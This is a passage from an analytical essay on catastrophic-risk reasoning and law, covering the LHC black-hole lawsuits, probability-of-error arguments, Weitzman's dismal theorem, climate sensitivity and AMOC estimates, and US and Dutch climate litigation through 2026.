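In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and several American agencies in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii. They argued that NEPA, the law behind the frost bacteria case, required an environmental impact statement before the LHC could run. They also relied on the European precautionary principle, which the judge, Helen Gillmor, rejected at the hearing because it had never become part of American law. According to the court's decision in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and sent a non-voting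 observer to CERN's council. On 26 September Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because this involvement was too small to count as a major federal action. She added that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges rejected the appeal for a different reason, holding that Wagner lacked standing. He had to show a credible threat of harm, but he had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm did not count as an injury. Even a credible fear would not have been enough, because the American government did not control the collider and so had not caused the alleged danger. CERN did control it, but Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no order from the court would have affected the collider.

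The point about control was enough to decide the appeal. The point about speculative fear is harder to apply to a catastrophe, because nobody can wait for the injury and then sue. Courts still need some threshold, or anyone with a frightening story could halt an experiment. The same court later let parents sue over nanosilver, but their children were quite likely to touch the product and the main doubt was whether it would hurt them, whereas Wagner could not show that a dangerous black hole would ever exist. The judges did not say what evidence would have made his fear credible, and they did not discuss the safety reports.

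Plaintiffs in Europe also failed. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because treaties give CERN immunity. In August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short email that gave no reasons. In Germany, a plaintiff wanted the government to use its membership of CERN to prevent operation at full power, and took her case to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court rejected her complaint in February 2010, holding that general distrust of physical theory was not enough and that she still had to show how the experiments might cause the alleged harm, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth. This is close to the European rule in *Pfizer* against purely hypothetical risks. None of these courts held a trial on whether the LHC was safe.

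### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mangano said in a 2008 talk that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance of even one suitable white dwarf surviving would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. That figure is only as reliable as the astronomy and physics behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) expresses this point as a formula for argument error, which also undermined Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory.

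Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with A true or with A false, so its probability is the sum of the two. The probability that X and A are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X given A, and the same holds when A is false. This gives:

**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)**

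A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

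A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation, with an example of each. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody knew about radioactivity. The designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

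Collider researchers have made mistakes in both risk assessment and engineering. Three CERN theorists reasoned in 1999 that if cosmic rays made dangerous strangelets, stars would absorb them and explode more often than astronomers observe. They calculated a risk of at most 2 in a billion a year and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, noticed that they had misunderstood their result, because a risk at that limit would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over such a run. In 2007 an LHC magnet failed during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the error.

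More arguments can shrink the gap. If a second argument is independent of the first, the extra risk arises only when both fail. The table continues the example, with the chance of catastrophe still 1 in 1,000 if every argument fails.

| Independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed | Chance that all are flawed | Risk from that possibility |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
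| **Two** | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| **Three** | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |

Real arguments are rarely fully independent. If a flaw in the first brings a 10% chance of a flaw in the second, the risk with two arguments is 1 in 10 million, rather than the 1 in a billion for independent arguments. The white dwarf argument is especially valuable because it does not depend on Hawking radiation. As Ord and colleagues read it, the 2008 paper makes three arguments in sequence. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, if they don't, they should also be unable to shed electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. Third, if they are stable and neutral, the stars show that they grow slowly.

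Ord and his colleagues still thought CERN needed to do more before proceeding. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a total risk of about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assuming it was that low.

This is the weakest part of their case, because retraction rates give some idea of how often arguments fail, but not of how often the world is dangerous when an argument for its safety fails. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, extra dimensions would have to exist at the right scale, and the black holes would have to be stable, stay in the Earth and grow quickly. The need for all these conditions could easily put the figure far below 0.15%, although these judgements rest on physics that might also be wrong. The formula is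 most useful for showing that a reported risk of one in a billion, or 1 in 10⁴⁰, should not settle the matter alone.

### Johnson's proposal for judges

Johnson notes that a judge cannot check the physics. She also cannot easily rely on experts, because about half the world's particle physicists use CERN and many of the rest know those who do. But she can examine how the safety case was produced by questioning witnesses under oath and demanding documents. Johnson wants the judge to ask whether the underlying theory is new or disputed, whether the authors or their field have made similar errors before, whether group loyalty or a tight schedule discouraged doubt, and whether the authors had something to gain. If the answers are bad enough, she could stop the experiment.

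CERN does poorly on several of these tests. Most of its 2008 safety group worked at CERN, and Giddings had already secured a visiting post there. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) adds that CERN told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero instead of very small. When a colleague praised the CERN theorist John Ellis for avoiding the word "probability" in a talk, Ellis agreed that it was deliberate.

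Johnson also counts the changing safety arguments against CERN. This criticism is fair for the confident assurance of 1999, which held for about two years. It is less fair for 2003, because nobody refuted the argument from evaporation and the 2008 paper added to it. A judge would need some understanding of the physics to tell whether a new argument replaced a failed one or supported one that still stood.

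The proposal also has a more general limit. Evidence of bias can give a judge reason to raise her estimate of P(not A), the probability that a safety case is unsound, but it is little help in estimating P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the case is unsound, and she needs both. Johnson does not claim that the LHC was dangerous. He thought the odds of disaster "quite slim" and left open whether a court should stop the collider.

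### Posner's sums and his review board

The American judge Richard Posner tried to weigh the risk directly in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued a human life at $50,000, doubled the total to allow for future generations, and got a cost of $600 trillion for human extinction, or about $500 trillion after discounting. He set the risk from RHIC at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years. Johnson reversed the result by lowering the value of a life to $35,000 and raising the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million.

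| | Posner | Johnson's variation |
|---|---|---|
| **Research benefits** | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| **Construction and operation** | −$1.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| **Expected loss from extinction** | −$0.5 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| **Net value** | −$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion |

Economists often value a life at about $5 million, which would raise the expected loss for people now alive to $30 billion. Posner admitted he had plucked the research benefit "out of the air". Cost-benefit analysis cannot settle the question when its inputs are this uncertain.

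Posner's proposal for a review board does not depend on the calculations. He wanted Congress to require a federal board to review projects in fields such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology, and to forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. The board could act before anyone had spent billions on a machine, and nobody would need standing to sue. But an American board would have had power only over RHIC, not the LHC.

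### The physicists' replies

CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, told Cartlidge that the 2008 report had been peer reviewed and that outside physicists on the laboratory's scientific policy committee had endorsed it. Kapusta similarly defends the Brookhaven committee, arguing that its members had mostly not worked together and that physicists enjoy finding fault with one another's calculations. Such scrutiny helps catch careless errors, but it is less effective against bias from an interest that all physicists share.

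Kapusta also warns against mistaking an upper limit on a risk for the risk itself. Someone eventually wins a lottery, but if the laws of nature do not permit dangerous strangelets, RHIC could run forever without making one. This is a good objection to treating Posner's 1 in 10 million as an estimate, though a regulator who has nothing better still has to use the limit.

The theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed ridiculed fears about the LHC by saying that quantum mechanics allows a minuscule chance that it will make dragons that eat people. Johnson answers that the critics relied on a specific mechanism from published physics, not on the tiny quantum chance of anything at all. Ord and his colleagues make a related point about dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for that to end the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

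Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, feared that a persuasive lawyer could beat a correct scientist in an American courtroom. Ellis thought that a court would have to ask whether the science was right, and that the evidence from cosmic rays answered every new speculation about danger. He called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". He was probably right about the danger, but if reviewers know the result in advance, outsiders have less reason to trust it. The reviewers are also less likely to find a gap in the argument, such as the difference between fast and slow black holes.

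Kent wanted people to agree first on a limit for acceptable risk, and independent experts to assess an experiment against that limit before anyone built it. The Brookhaven report shows why the limit should come first. On one set of assumptions, the report could show only that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 5,000, and it called this "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the revised report changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 and no longer offered an opinion on how much risk was acceptable.

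## Estimating the chance of extreme climate change

Physicists defended their colliders by pointing to stars that had survived similar collisions. Climate scientists cannot offer that kind of reassurance, because carbon dioxide certainly warms the planet and only the amount is uncertain. They have good evidence about the most likely amount of warming, but the chance of an extreme amount is much harder to estimate and may matter more in deciding what precautions to take.

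### Climate sensitivity and the feedback formula

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a lasting doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. If nothing else changed, a doubling would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and warming melts snow and ice that would have reflected sunlight. Clouds change as well. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, combine these feedbacks into a single number, *f*, which is the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks. The final warming is then 1.2°C plus *f* times itself, which gives:

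**Climate sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − *f*)**

Climate models of the time suggested an *f* of about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

| Feedback strength *f* | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.39 (two standard deviations below the centre) | 2.0°C |
| 0.52 | 2.5°C |
| **0.65** | **3.4°C** |
| 0.78 | 5.5°C |
| 0.91 (two standard deviations above) | 13.3°C |

If the true *f* is 0.26 below the central estimate, the warming is about 1.5°C lower, but if it is 0.26 above, the warming is about 10°C higher. Symmetric uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore produces a long upper tail in the distribution of possible warming.

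Roe and Baker concluded that better measurements of feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity. Hannart and colleagues (2009) replied that, on the same assumptions, the range shrinks almost in proportion to the error in the feedbacks, but they were measuring different things. If the standard deviation of *f* falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5°C and 8°C stays at 18%, which supports Roe and Baker. But the chance of more than 8°C falls from 16% to 2%, a large improvement for someone worried about catastrophe.

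Statistical choices also raised the estimated chance of high climate sensitivity. *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, from 2006, criticises researchers who started by treating every sensitivity in a wide range as equally likely. If the range runs from 0 to 20°C, this assumption implies a 75% chance of more than 5°C before anyone looks at the data. A more plausible starting assumption, or more of the available data, gave a 95% upper limit close to 4°C. Sunstein similarly objected to giving danger and safety equal odds when nobody knows the probability.

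### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the likely range of climate sensitivity at 2°C to 4.5°C but could not exclude much higher values. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought these values should dominate the economic analysis of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he averaged 22 studies and got about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C.

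Weitzman then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming would release, for example from thawing permafrost. An earlier study suggested that this would add 0.067 to *f*. Near the top of the range, this small addition raises 7°C to about 11.5°C and 10°C to about 22.6°C. His rounded estimates, which he called "unbelievably crude", were a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries.

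His main result, the dismal theorem, does not depend on them. The argument has four steps:

1. People have limited data. They must estimate how widely future outcomes could vary from a finite number of observations, which include few or no disasters.
2. This gives the distribution a heavy tail. If outcomes followed a bell curve of known width, extreme ones would quickly become negligible. Because the width is uncertain, an analyst has to average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. The result is a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks much more slowly. More data make the tail thinner but never turn it back into a bell curve.
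3. Welfare falls without bound. In the welfare function that economists commonly use, each further loss hurts more as consumption approaches zero, and there is no limit to how much.
4. The expected loss therefore has no limit, because the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks.

Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption and η (eta) a measure of aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth e^(−η*y*), which grows exponentially as *y* falls. The probability of such low consumption shrinks only as a power of *y*, such as 1/|*y*|⁵. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite. Taken literally, this result means that people today should give up any amount to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. The worst outcomes determine the conclusion, as they do with maximin, but Weitzman reached it by using expected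 value.

A made-up example shows the difference between thin and heavy tails. Suppose that a disaster halves consumption one or more times, and that welfare is −1 divided by consumption. One halving lowers welfare by 1 unit, two lower it by 3, and *k* lower it by 2ᵏ − 1. Both distributions below give a 1% chance of exactly one halving. With the thin tail, each additional halving makes the outcome ten times less likely. With the heavy tail, the chance of *k* halvings is 1% divided by *k*³.

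| Halvings | Welfare loss | Chance, thin tail | Chance, heavy tail | Loss × chance, thin | Loss × chance, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 31 | 1 in a million | 1 in 12,500 | 0.00003 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 800,000 | Almost 0 | 1.3 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10³¹ | 1 in 2.7 million | Almost 0 | 400 |

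The overall chance of a disaster is almost the same, 1.1% with the thin tail and 1.2% with the heavy one, so people could hardly distinguish the two through ordinary experience. But the expected loss is about 0.014 with the thin tail and infinite with the heavy one.

### Is the infinity real?

Twenty halvings would cut consumption to about a millionth of today's level, and people would die long before that. Most objections to the theorem start from this point. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In 2011 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense to put an unlimited value on the last bit of consumption. If that value is limited, the expected loss is finite even with a heavy tail, and a thin tail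 can sometimes justify more spending than a heavy one. A society's willingness to pay is also limited, because it cannot pay more than everything it has.

Weitzman had anticipated this objection. He set a floor under consumption, based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If they value a life at about 100 times yearly consumption, a rough average of real estimates, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If survival is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1%. In the example, a floor has the following effect:

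| Lowest possible consumption | Expected loss, thin tail | Expected loss, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| One millionth | 0.014 | 15 |
| No floor | 0.014 | Infinite |

The floor on consumption affects the answer only when the tail is heavy, and nobody knows how to set it for a whole civilisation. Weitzman calculated that a society valuing its survival at 1,000 times yearly consumption would give up about 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. At 100 times, the same formula gives 33%.

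This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that removing the infinity solves the problem. But the critics are right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending. With the 1% floor, the heavy tail makes the expected loss about two and a half times as large, which is a reason to cut emissions more deeply but not to give up nearly everything. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

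Economists know even less about the damage from extreme warming than about its probability. Most of their models fitted a simple curve to the damage expected from 2°C or 3°C and then extended it. If the usual curve gives a 3% loss of consumption at 3°C, it gives only 26% at 10°C and 58% at 20°C. Weitzman thought warming of 10°C to 20°C would "effectively destroy planet Earth as we know it". He preferred a steeper curve, which fits equally well at 3°C but gives a 74% loss at 20°C. He admitted that nobody could prove which curve was better.

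A critic might also object that the theorem applies to every imaginable catastrophe. Weitzman accepted that it might apply to several others, including nanotechnology, strangelets and "runaway computer systems", but he thought they differed in how much people already knew. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike. Countless mutations have already undergone natural selection, so a modified crop is unlikely to outcompete wild plants. But greenhouse gases may never have risen this fast before. Taleb, who also bases his argument on the risk of ruin, reached the opposite conclusion about modified crops, so judging each danger requires evidence about it as well as the mathematics of tails.

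### How the range narrowed

Climate science has four main sources of such evidence:

- Basic physics gives the 1.2°C of warming before feedbacks, which scientists generally accept.
- Ice cores, sediments and fossils record past climates. They are the only direct evidence of how the Earth behaves at very different levels of carbon dioxide.
- Scientists observe the present climate continuously. Thermometer records go back to the 19th century, and satellites now measure the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy that arrives from the Sun and the energy that leaves.
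- Research groups around the world build their own climate models and compare the results. The models share some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

The temperature record has done little to establish the upper limit of climate sensitivity. Rovang, in *Climate Sensitivity*, describes two runs of one model, with sensitivities of 3°C and 4°C. Their temperatures differed by less than 0.01°C in 2000 and by 0.18°C in 2025, but by 1.3°C in 2300. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains that the record should become more informative as carbon dioxide rises and its effect becomes easier to distinguish from natural variation. This is another example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the better evidence arrives along with the warming.

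The last ice age is a better test of high sensitivity values. Suppose the ice sheets and low carbon dioxide of its coldest period, about 20,000 years ago, cooled the planet twice as strongly as doubling carbon dioxide warms it. A sensitivity of 3°C would then imply about 6°C of cooling, and a sensitivity of 7°C about 14°C. Reconstructions put the real cooling at roughly 5°C to 7°C. The actual calculation is more complicated, but *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) confirms that the ice age constrains the upper end of the range more tightly than the recent record can.

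*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of individual feedbacks, the historical record and past climates. It found that a sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three, and that the ice age provided strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. For sensitivity to be very high, several kinds of evidence would have to be wrong in the same direction, which is much less likely than an error in one. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

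That leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C, compared with Weitzman's 5% chance of more than 7°C. Adding his permafrost adjustment raises the newer figure from 5°C to about 7°C, well below his adjusted figure of 11.5°C.

Warming of 7°C would still be disastrous, but it is far from the figures that made Weitzman's case so alarming.

Researchers still disagree about the remaining range. Rovang reports that in 2023 James Hansen and colleagues used the ice ages to estimate a sensitivity of 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C. A year later Vince Cooper and colleagues used similar evidence, corrected for the uneven geographic pattern of the cooling, and estimated 2.1°C to 4.1°C. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret satellite data. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the recent growth in the energy imbalance. A 2026 study by Bimpiri,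 Hocking and Mauritsen found that models with sensitivities of 3°C to 5°C match the imbalance's size, and thought natural variation or errors in the models' inputs could explain the mismatch in its growth. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, expect more warming this century than was previously projected. These results are mostly evidence against the low end of the range and add little support for a sensitivity of 7°C or 10°C.

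Weitzman's concern about permafrost has held up fairly well. *Overlooked Climate Feedback Loops Could Make Global Warming 30% Worse* (Lapointe, 2026) reports a study in which emissions caused by warming add 0.2°C to 0.4°C by 2100, or 20% to 30% of the human-caused warming after 2020. Weitzman's adjustment of 0.067 raises the central sensitivity by a similar proportion, 24% (from 3.4°C to 4.2°C), though over a longer period. The adjustment has a very large effect only when the other feedbacks are already very strong, which the ice-age evidence makes unlikely.

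Extreme warming also requires high emissions. According to IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time*, the highest of the new standard scenarios has 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2024 and 2100, about half as much as the previous highest scenario. Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, expects about 2.9°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, but thinks 4°C is possible if climate sensitivity is high and carbon feedbacks are strong.

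### The Atlantic overturning circulation

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state, even if warming stops. The best-known candidate is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the currents that bring warm water north and help keep western Europe mild. Scientists broadly expect it to weaken, but they disagree about how much and about whether it could collapse, which usually means losing about 80% of its strength.

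climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) compares the main estimates. With intermediate emissions, climate models taken together give anything from a 5% strengthening to a 69% weakening by 2100. Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to models that match observations and narrowed this to a weakening of 43% to 59%. A year earlier, Bonan and colleagues had used a different method of the same general kind and got 18% to 43% across all emission scenarios. The two ranges barely touch, so at least one method probably understates its uncertainty. Weighting also cannot correct a flaw that all the models share, and most of them leave out meltwater from Greenland.

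Some news reports wrongly presented Portmann's central estimate, a 51% weakening, as a 50% chance of collapse. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf did put the chance of a shutdown above 50%, but that was his own judgement, based partly on a 2025 study by Drijfhout and colleagues. They estimated that the circulation would eventually shut down in about 25% of models under low emissions, 37% under intermediate emissions and 70% under high emissions. These figures are shares of models, not probabilities for the real ocean. Another 2025 study, covered in Scientific American's *Crucial Ocean-Current System Is Safe from Climate Collapse―for Now*, found that a complete collapse was unlikely even with severe warming.

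MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report that 61 specialists who met in June 2026 could not agree on whether the circulation has weakened since about 1850, or whether realistic warming could push it past a tipping point. The specialists agreed that about 20 years of direct measurements are too few to separate human influence from natural variation. Evidence that the circulation collapsed completely in the distant past is also weaker than scientists once thought. Past climates and continuous observation, which did much to narrow estimates of climate sensitivity, are therefore much less help in estimating the chance of a collapse.

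The specialists also agreed that statistical early-warning signals are not ready for use. These methods measure whether a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, which may happen near a tipping point, but they can give false alarms. Governments therefore cannot count on a warning before a tipping point is reached.

There may not even be a fixed temperature at which the circulation collapses. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) describes two simulations at Utrecht University. The circulation remained stable even at 5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at around 2°C when it rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, about today's rate. Other models may behave differently, but if this one is right, no single temperature limit can guarantee safety, and slowing emissions would reduce the risk even if the planet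 eventually warmed by the same amount.

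## Climate risk before regulators and courts

Regulators in the United States could limit greenhouse gases without an agreed figure for the chance of extreme warming. Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress chose those words in 1977, after a lawsuit about leaded petrol.

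### *Ethyl Corp.* and danger before harm

By 1973 refiners had been adding lead to petrol for half a century to stop engines knocking. Doctors knew that large doses of lead were poisonous, but people also absorbed it from food, water and old paint, so nobody could prove how much harm came from exhaust. That year the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in stages. The law then covered fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, argued that this wording required the agency to prove actual harm.

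A panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the company, but the full court upheld the rule 5 to 4 in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* in March 1976. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a danger exists before anyone gets hurt, so the agency could act on a significant risk. The more severe the harm, the less probable it had to be, a standard close to expected value. Wright added that when Congress writes a precautionary law and the science is unsettled, judges should not insist on step-by-step proof of cause and effect. The agency still had to justify its conclusion with evidence.

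Congress adopted this view in 1977, when it replaced "will endanger" and similar phrases across the Act with the present wording. The lead rule looks very good in hindsight. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, closely following the decline in leaded petrol, and later studies linked even low levels to lower intelligence in children. But lead was an easier case than climate change, because everyone accepted that it was toxic and argued mainly about the dose.

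### *Massachusetts v. EPA* and the 2009 finding

In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. It argued that the Clean Air Act covered only local air pollution, and that even if it could regulate these gases, doing so would be neither effective nor appropriate while the science was still developing (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). Massachusetts and other states sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for them 5 to 4.

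The states first had to show standing. Massachusetts owned coastal land that the rising sea was already eroding, and the EPA controlled part of the cause, since American vehicles made what the Court called a "meaningful contribution" to greenhouse gas concentrations. The Court rejected the government's argument that regulating vehicle emissions would not solve the problem, replying that agencies usually "whittle away" at large problems over time. In his suit over the Large Hadron Collider, Wagner could show neither harm already under way nor a defendant that controlled part of the cause.

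The justices then held that greenhouse gases clearly fit the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. The EPA could decline to regulate only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide. Listing uncertainties was not enough unless they were so profound that the agency could not form a reasoned judgement. The ruling is the weak version of the precautionary principle in a binding form, since doubt alone no longer excused inaction.

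In December 2009 the EPA issued the endangerment finding, which concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to the danger. The agency set the first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles the next year. Industry groups and several states challenged the finding, and in 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA*. The challengers argued that the agency had not specified the concentration at which the gases became dangerous. The court, citing *Ethyl*, answered that the Clean Air Act required no such threshold and that an agency that waited for certainty could often only react to harm. The Supreme Court later reviewed a related permit rule but not the finding.

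### The rescission of February 2026

The EPA rescinded the finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles on 12 February 2026. Its August 2025 proposal had included the scientific argument that the causes and effects of climate change were too uncertain to support the finding. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the agency relied on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticise the conventional account. On 30 January 2026 a federal court declared that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and records and a fair balance of views.

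The EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule and kept the legal ones. One relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

| Legal ground | The EPA's reasoning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Local harm** | Section 202(a) covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure | The section does not mention local exposure, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007 |
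| **Small contribution** | New American vehicles must themselves contribute enough to the harm, and their effect is trivial | The Court called the contribution from American vehicles meaningful |
| **Cost and futility** | The agency must consider cost before it finds a danger, and vehicle standards would not measurably affect the climate | The Court treated the existence of a danger and the design of the rules as separate questions |
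| **Major questions** | Congress has not clearly given the agency this power | The Court found the text clear, but it has applied the doctrine more strictly since |

Law and science overlap more than the table suggests. Kranz and colleagues point out that two of the legal grounds depend on the scientific conclusion that the emissions are too small to matter. The final rule also describes the links between emissions and harm as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote", which is an argument about evidence. It amounts to requiring the step-by-step proof that the *Ethyl* court refused to require.

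The futility argument is also weaker than it sounds, because an effect can be too small to measure and still be worth paying for. Suppose a rule prevents 0.01°C of warming, which natural variation would hide, and each degree of warming costs the world $2 trillion a year. The rule would then prevent $20 billion of damage a year. Its costs might be higher, and most of the benefit would go to other countries, so someone could reasonably oppose it as too expensive, but not as futile. If every country treated the emissions from each of its industries as negligible, no country would regulate the harm those emissions cause together.

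If the EPA had rescinded the finding on scientific grounds, a later administration could have restored it when the evidence improved. But if the courts agree that the Act gives the agency no authority over greenhouse gases, no later administration could use the Act to regulate them, however strong the evidence, unless Congress changed the law.

### The litigation in late 2026

Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February, the day the rule was published, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA’s Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Eighteen young people and an association for electric transport filed their own challenges that week, and 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties followed in March. In April many of the challengers also asked the EPA to reconsider, because the final rule relied on technical analysis the agency did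 after the public comment period closed.

The case has moved slowly. In April the court postponed the main written arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). The young challengers asked the court in May to suspend the rescission, and in July most of the states and environmental groups asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could redo its futility analysis. Menton, who supports the rescission, suspects that the challengers want to delay a ruling until a new president takes office in 2029. That motive is plausible, but their complaint about the undisclosed analysis may still be right. Delay also hurts them, because the rescission remains in force unless the court suspends it. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 19 November.

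It will probably reach a Supreme Court very different from the one that decided *Massachusetts*. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, published at Georgetown's law school, notes that none of the five justices in the 2007 majority remain, while three of the four dissenters do.

Meanwhile, on 14 September, the EPA repealed its 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to remove their remaining greenhouse gas limits, as Jones reports in *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (2026). Environmental groups sued three days later, and a coalition of states, counties and cities sued on 1 October.

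These repeals are hard to reconcile with the government's position in another case. Boulder, Colorado, wants oil companies to pay for climate damage under state law, and the Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October about whether federal law blocks such claims. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, explains that the Justice Department supports the companies partly by arguing that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases. In the power plant repeal, the EPA argued, as expected, that the Act gives it no such role. The government can still argue that the Constitution reserves interstate and international matters to federal authorities, but a company that no longer faces federal limits may find it harder to avoid liability under state law.

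### *Urgenda* and the Dutch emissions target

The American courts decided whether an agency had the power, and sometimes the duty, to act. Dutch courts went further and ordered the government to meet a specific emissions target. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the government on behalf of itself and almost 900 citizens. In 2015 a court in The Hague ruled that the country had to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government had been planning a smaller cut. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order on 20 December 2019.

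The Supreme Court based its decision on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. These rights oblige a state to protect people from a real and immediate risk, and the government argued that climate change was too general and too distant to count. The court disagreed, taking "immediate" to mean that a risk directly threatens people, not that it will materialise soon. Applying precaution, it held that a government must take suitable measures once there is a sufficiently genuine possibility that a serious danger will materialise, even if this is not certain.

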